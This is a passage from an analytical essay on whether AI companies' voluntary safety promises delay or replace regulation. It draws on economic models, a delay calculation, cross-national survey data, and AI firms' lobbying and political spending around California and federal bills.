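Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their toxic emissions when membership increased. As in Segerson and Miceli's model, companies offer a lot only while the threat of a law is real, so the public needs to remain able and willing to campaign.

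The public must also know what the promise is worth. If people believe that companies are providing $75 million of protection when the true figure is $20 million, they won't campaign, and will end up $50 million worse off than if they had campaigned successfully. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that people can make this kind of mistake when a whole industry promises very little. The mistake is more likely with AI, because few outsiders can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one.

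Other economic models give more reason for concern. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell) considered two competing companies and a regulator about to set a minimum standard. If the company with the better product can commit to a level of quality first, the regulator sets a weaker standard and the public is worse off overall. In the *Private Politics and Public Regulation* model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) found that whether the public gains or loses depends on which policy tools the regulator has.

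A simple calculation shows how much delay a promise can justify. Suppose that a law would pass in *T* years if companies promised nothing. A promise provides a share *v* of the law's protection from today, but delays the law by *D* years. The public gains *vT* before the law would have passed and loses (1 − *v*)*D* afterwards, so the promise does harm overall if

*D* > *vT* / (1 − *v*).

| Share of the law's protection that the promise provides | Longest worthwhile delay if the law was 2 years away | Longest worthwhile delay if the law was 5 years away |
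|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 3 months | Almost 7 months |
| 30% | 10 months | 2 years and 2 months |
| 60% | 3 years | 7 years and 6 months |

A weak promise is most likely to do harm when a good law is close. If no law is expected, even a weak promise helps as long as the company keeps it. The calculation counts every year equally, but if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, the years without a law will be worse than the years the promise covered, so the longest worthwhile delay will be shorter than the table shows.

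### Who people want to control AI

A voluntary promise can reduce demand for AI laws only if that demand exists. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, respondents on average strongly agreed that AI requires regulation.

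Each person then made nine choices, each between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals developed by government roughly 3 points more often than those developed by companies.

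That preference also varied by country and subject. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government, those in Brazil slightly favoured the companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people preferred government for policing and warfare but were divided on the workplace. Even proposals from technology firms received average ratings above the middle of the scale.

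Most people therefore seem to care more about whether the rules make them safer than about who writes them. A company could fairly argue that a strong voluntary safeguard gives the public much of what it wants. But an industry-wide promise that merely sounds strong might also satisfy people who would otherwise have asked for a law. Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell people about companies' safety promises, so their experiment can't show whether such promises would change anyone's mind.

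Evidence on whether trust lowers support for regulation is mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support AI regulation as people who didn't. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) linked high trust in AI itself to lower support for government intervention. A safety promise might raise trust in a company, in its products or in both. Both findings are only correlations, and people who already dislike regulation may be more inclined to trust the technology.

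### What the companies ask legislators for

AI companies that make safety promises don't all oppose legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature had passed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington to agree on them. The endorsement helped the bill's supporters answer the claim that no leading developer could accept it. Complying would also take Anthropic fairly little extra work, because it already published a safety framework and system cards.

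Anthropic was more hesitant about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In 2024 it asked for changes that limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, and after legislators amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's record fits the pattern in the experiments, since the company was more willing to support a law that copied its own practice than one that went further.

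OpenAI also opposed SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Its concern about conflicting rules was reasonable, and the European code is tied to a binding law. But an agreement with a federal agency could be purely voluntary, in which case a promise would have replaced a legal duty.

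A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53. Constantin reports that it asked for monitoring of models in training and stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The change of position could be sincere and also benefit OpenAI commercially. Dana and Nadler cite an economic argument that some companies adopt expensive measures hoping to trigger regulation that burdens their competitors. Legislators should therefore check whether such a law would shut out smaller developers without improving safety.

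Political spending is further evidence of what people in the industry want. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national policy over separate state laws, and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta financed its own political groups to support candidates in state elections.

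Brockman contributed his own money, so it would be unfair to treat the contribution as OpenAI's official position. Supporters of a national policy may sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would be worse than one. But if a national policy replaced the state laws with something weaker, companies would be freer to break the promises that SB 53 now enforces. Customers who reward a company for its promises therefore have reason to look at its lobbying too. Anthropic's donation deserves the same scrutiny, because laws based on its existing safeguards would cost its competitors more than they would cost Anthropic.

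Voluntary promises have not prevented all legislation. California, New York and Illinois all built their laws around the companies' safety frameworks, which supports the view that promises can make a law easier to pass. But these laws also leave the rules to the companies, as a critic would expect if the promises had persuaded legislators to ask for less. We cannot know what the states would have passed if the companies had promised nothing.

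### A bill and an accord on the same day

Opponents in the US Senate reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory AI safety reviews on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. The timing is weak evidence that the voluntary accord caused the bill to fail.

President Trump's existing opposition to federal AI legislation could explain both why his administration sought a voluntary accord and why his allies in the Senate would resist a bill. The bill might have failed on the same day even if nobody had signed the accord. Even so, the bill could have helped secure the outside audits, if the companies accepted them partly because they feared that Congress would impose something stricter.

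Trump's remark that AI firms should police themselves is weak evidence that the accord delayed legislation, because he opposed legislation before the companies signed. The evidence would be stronger if a senator who had supported mandatory reviews before the accord then cited it as a reason to vote against them.
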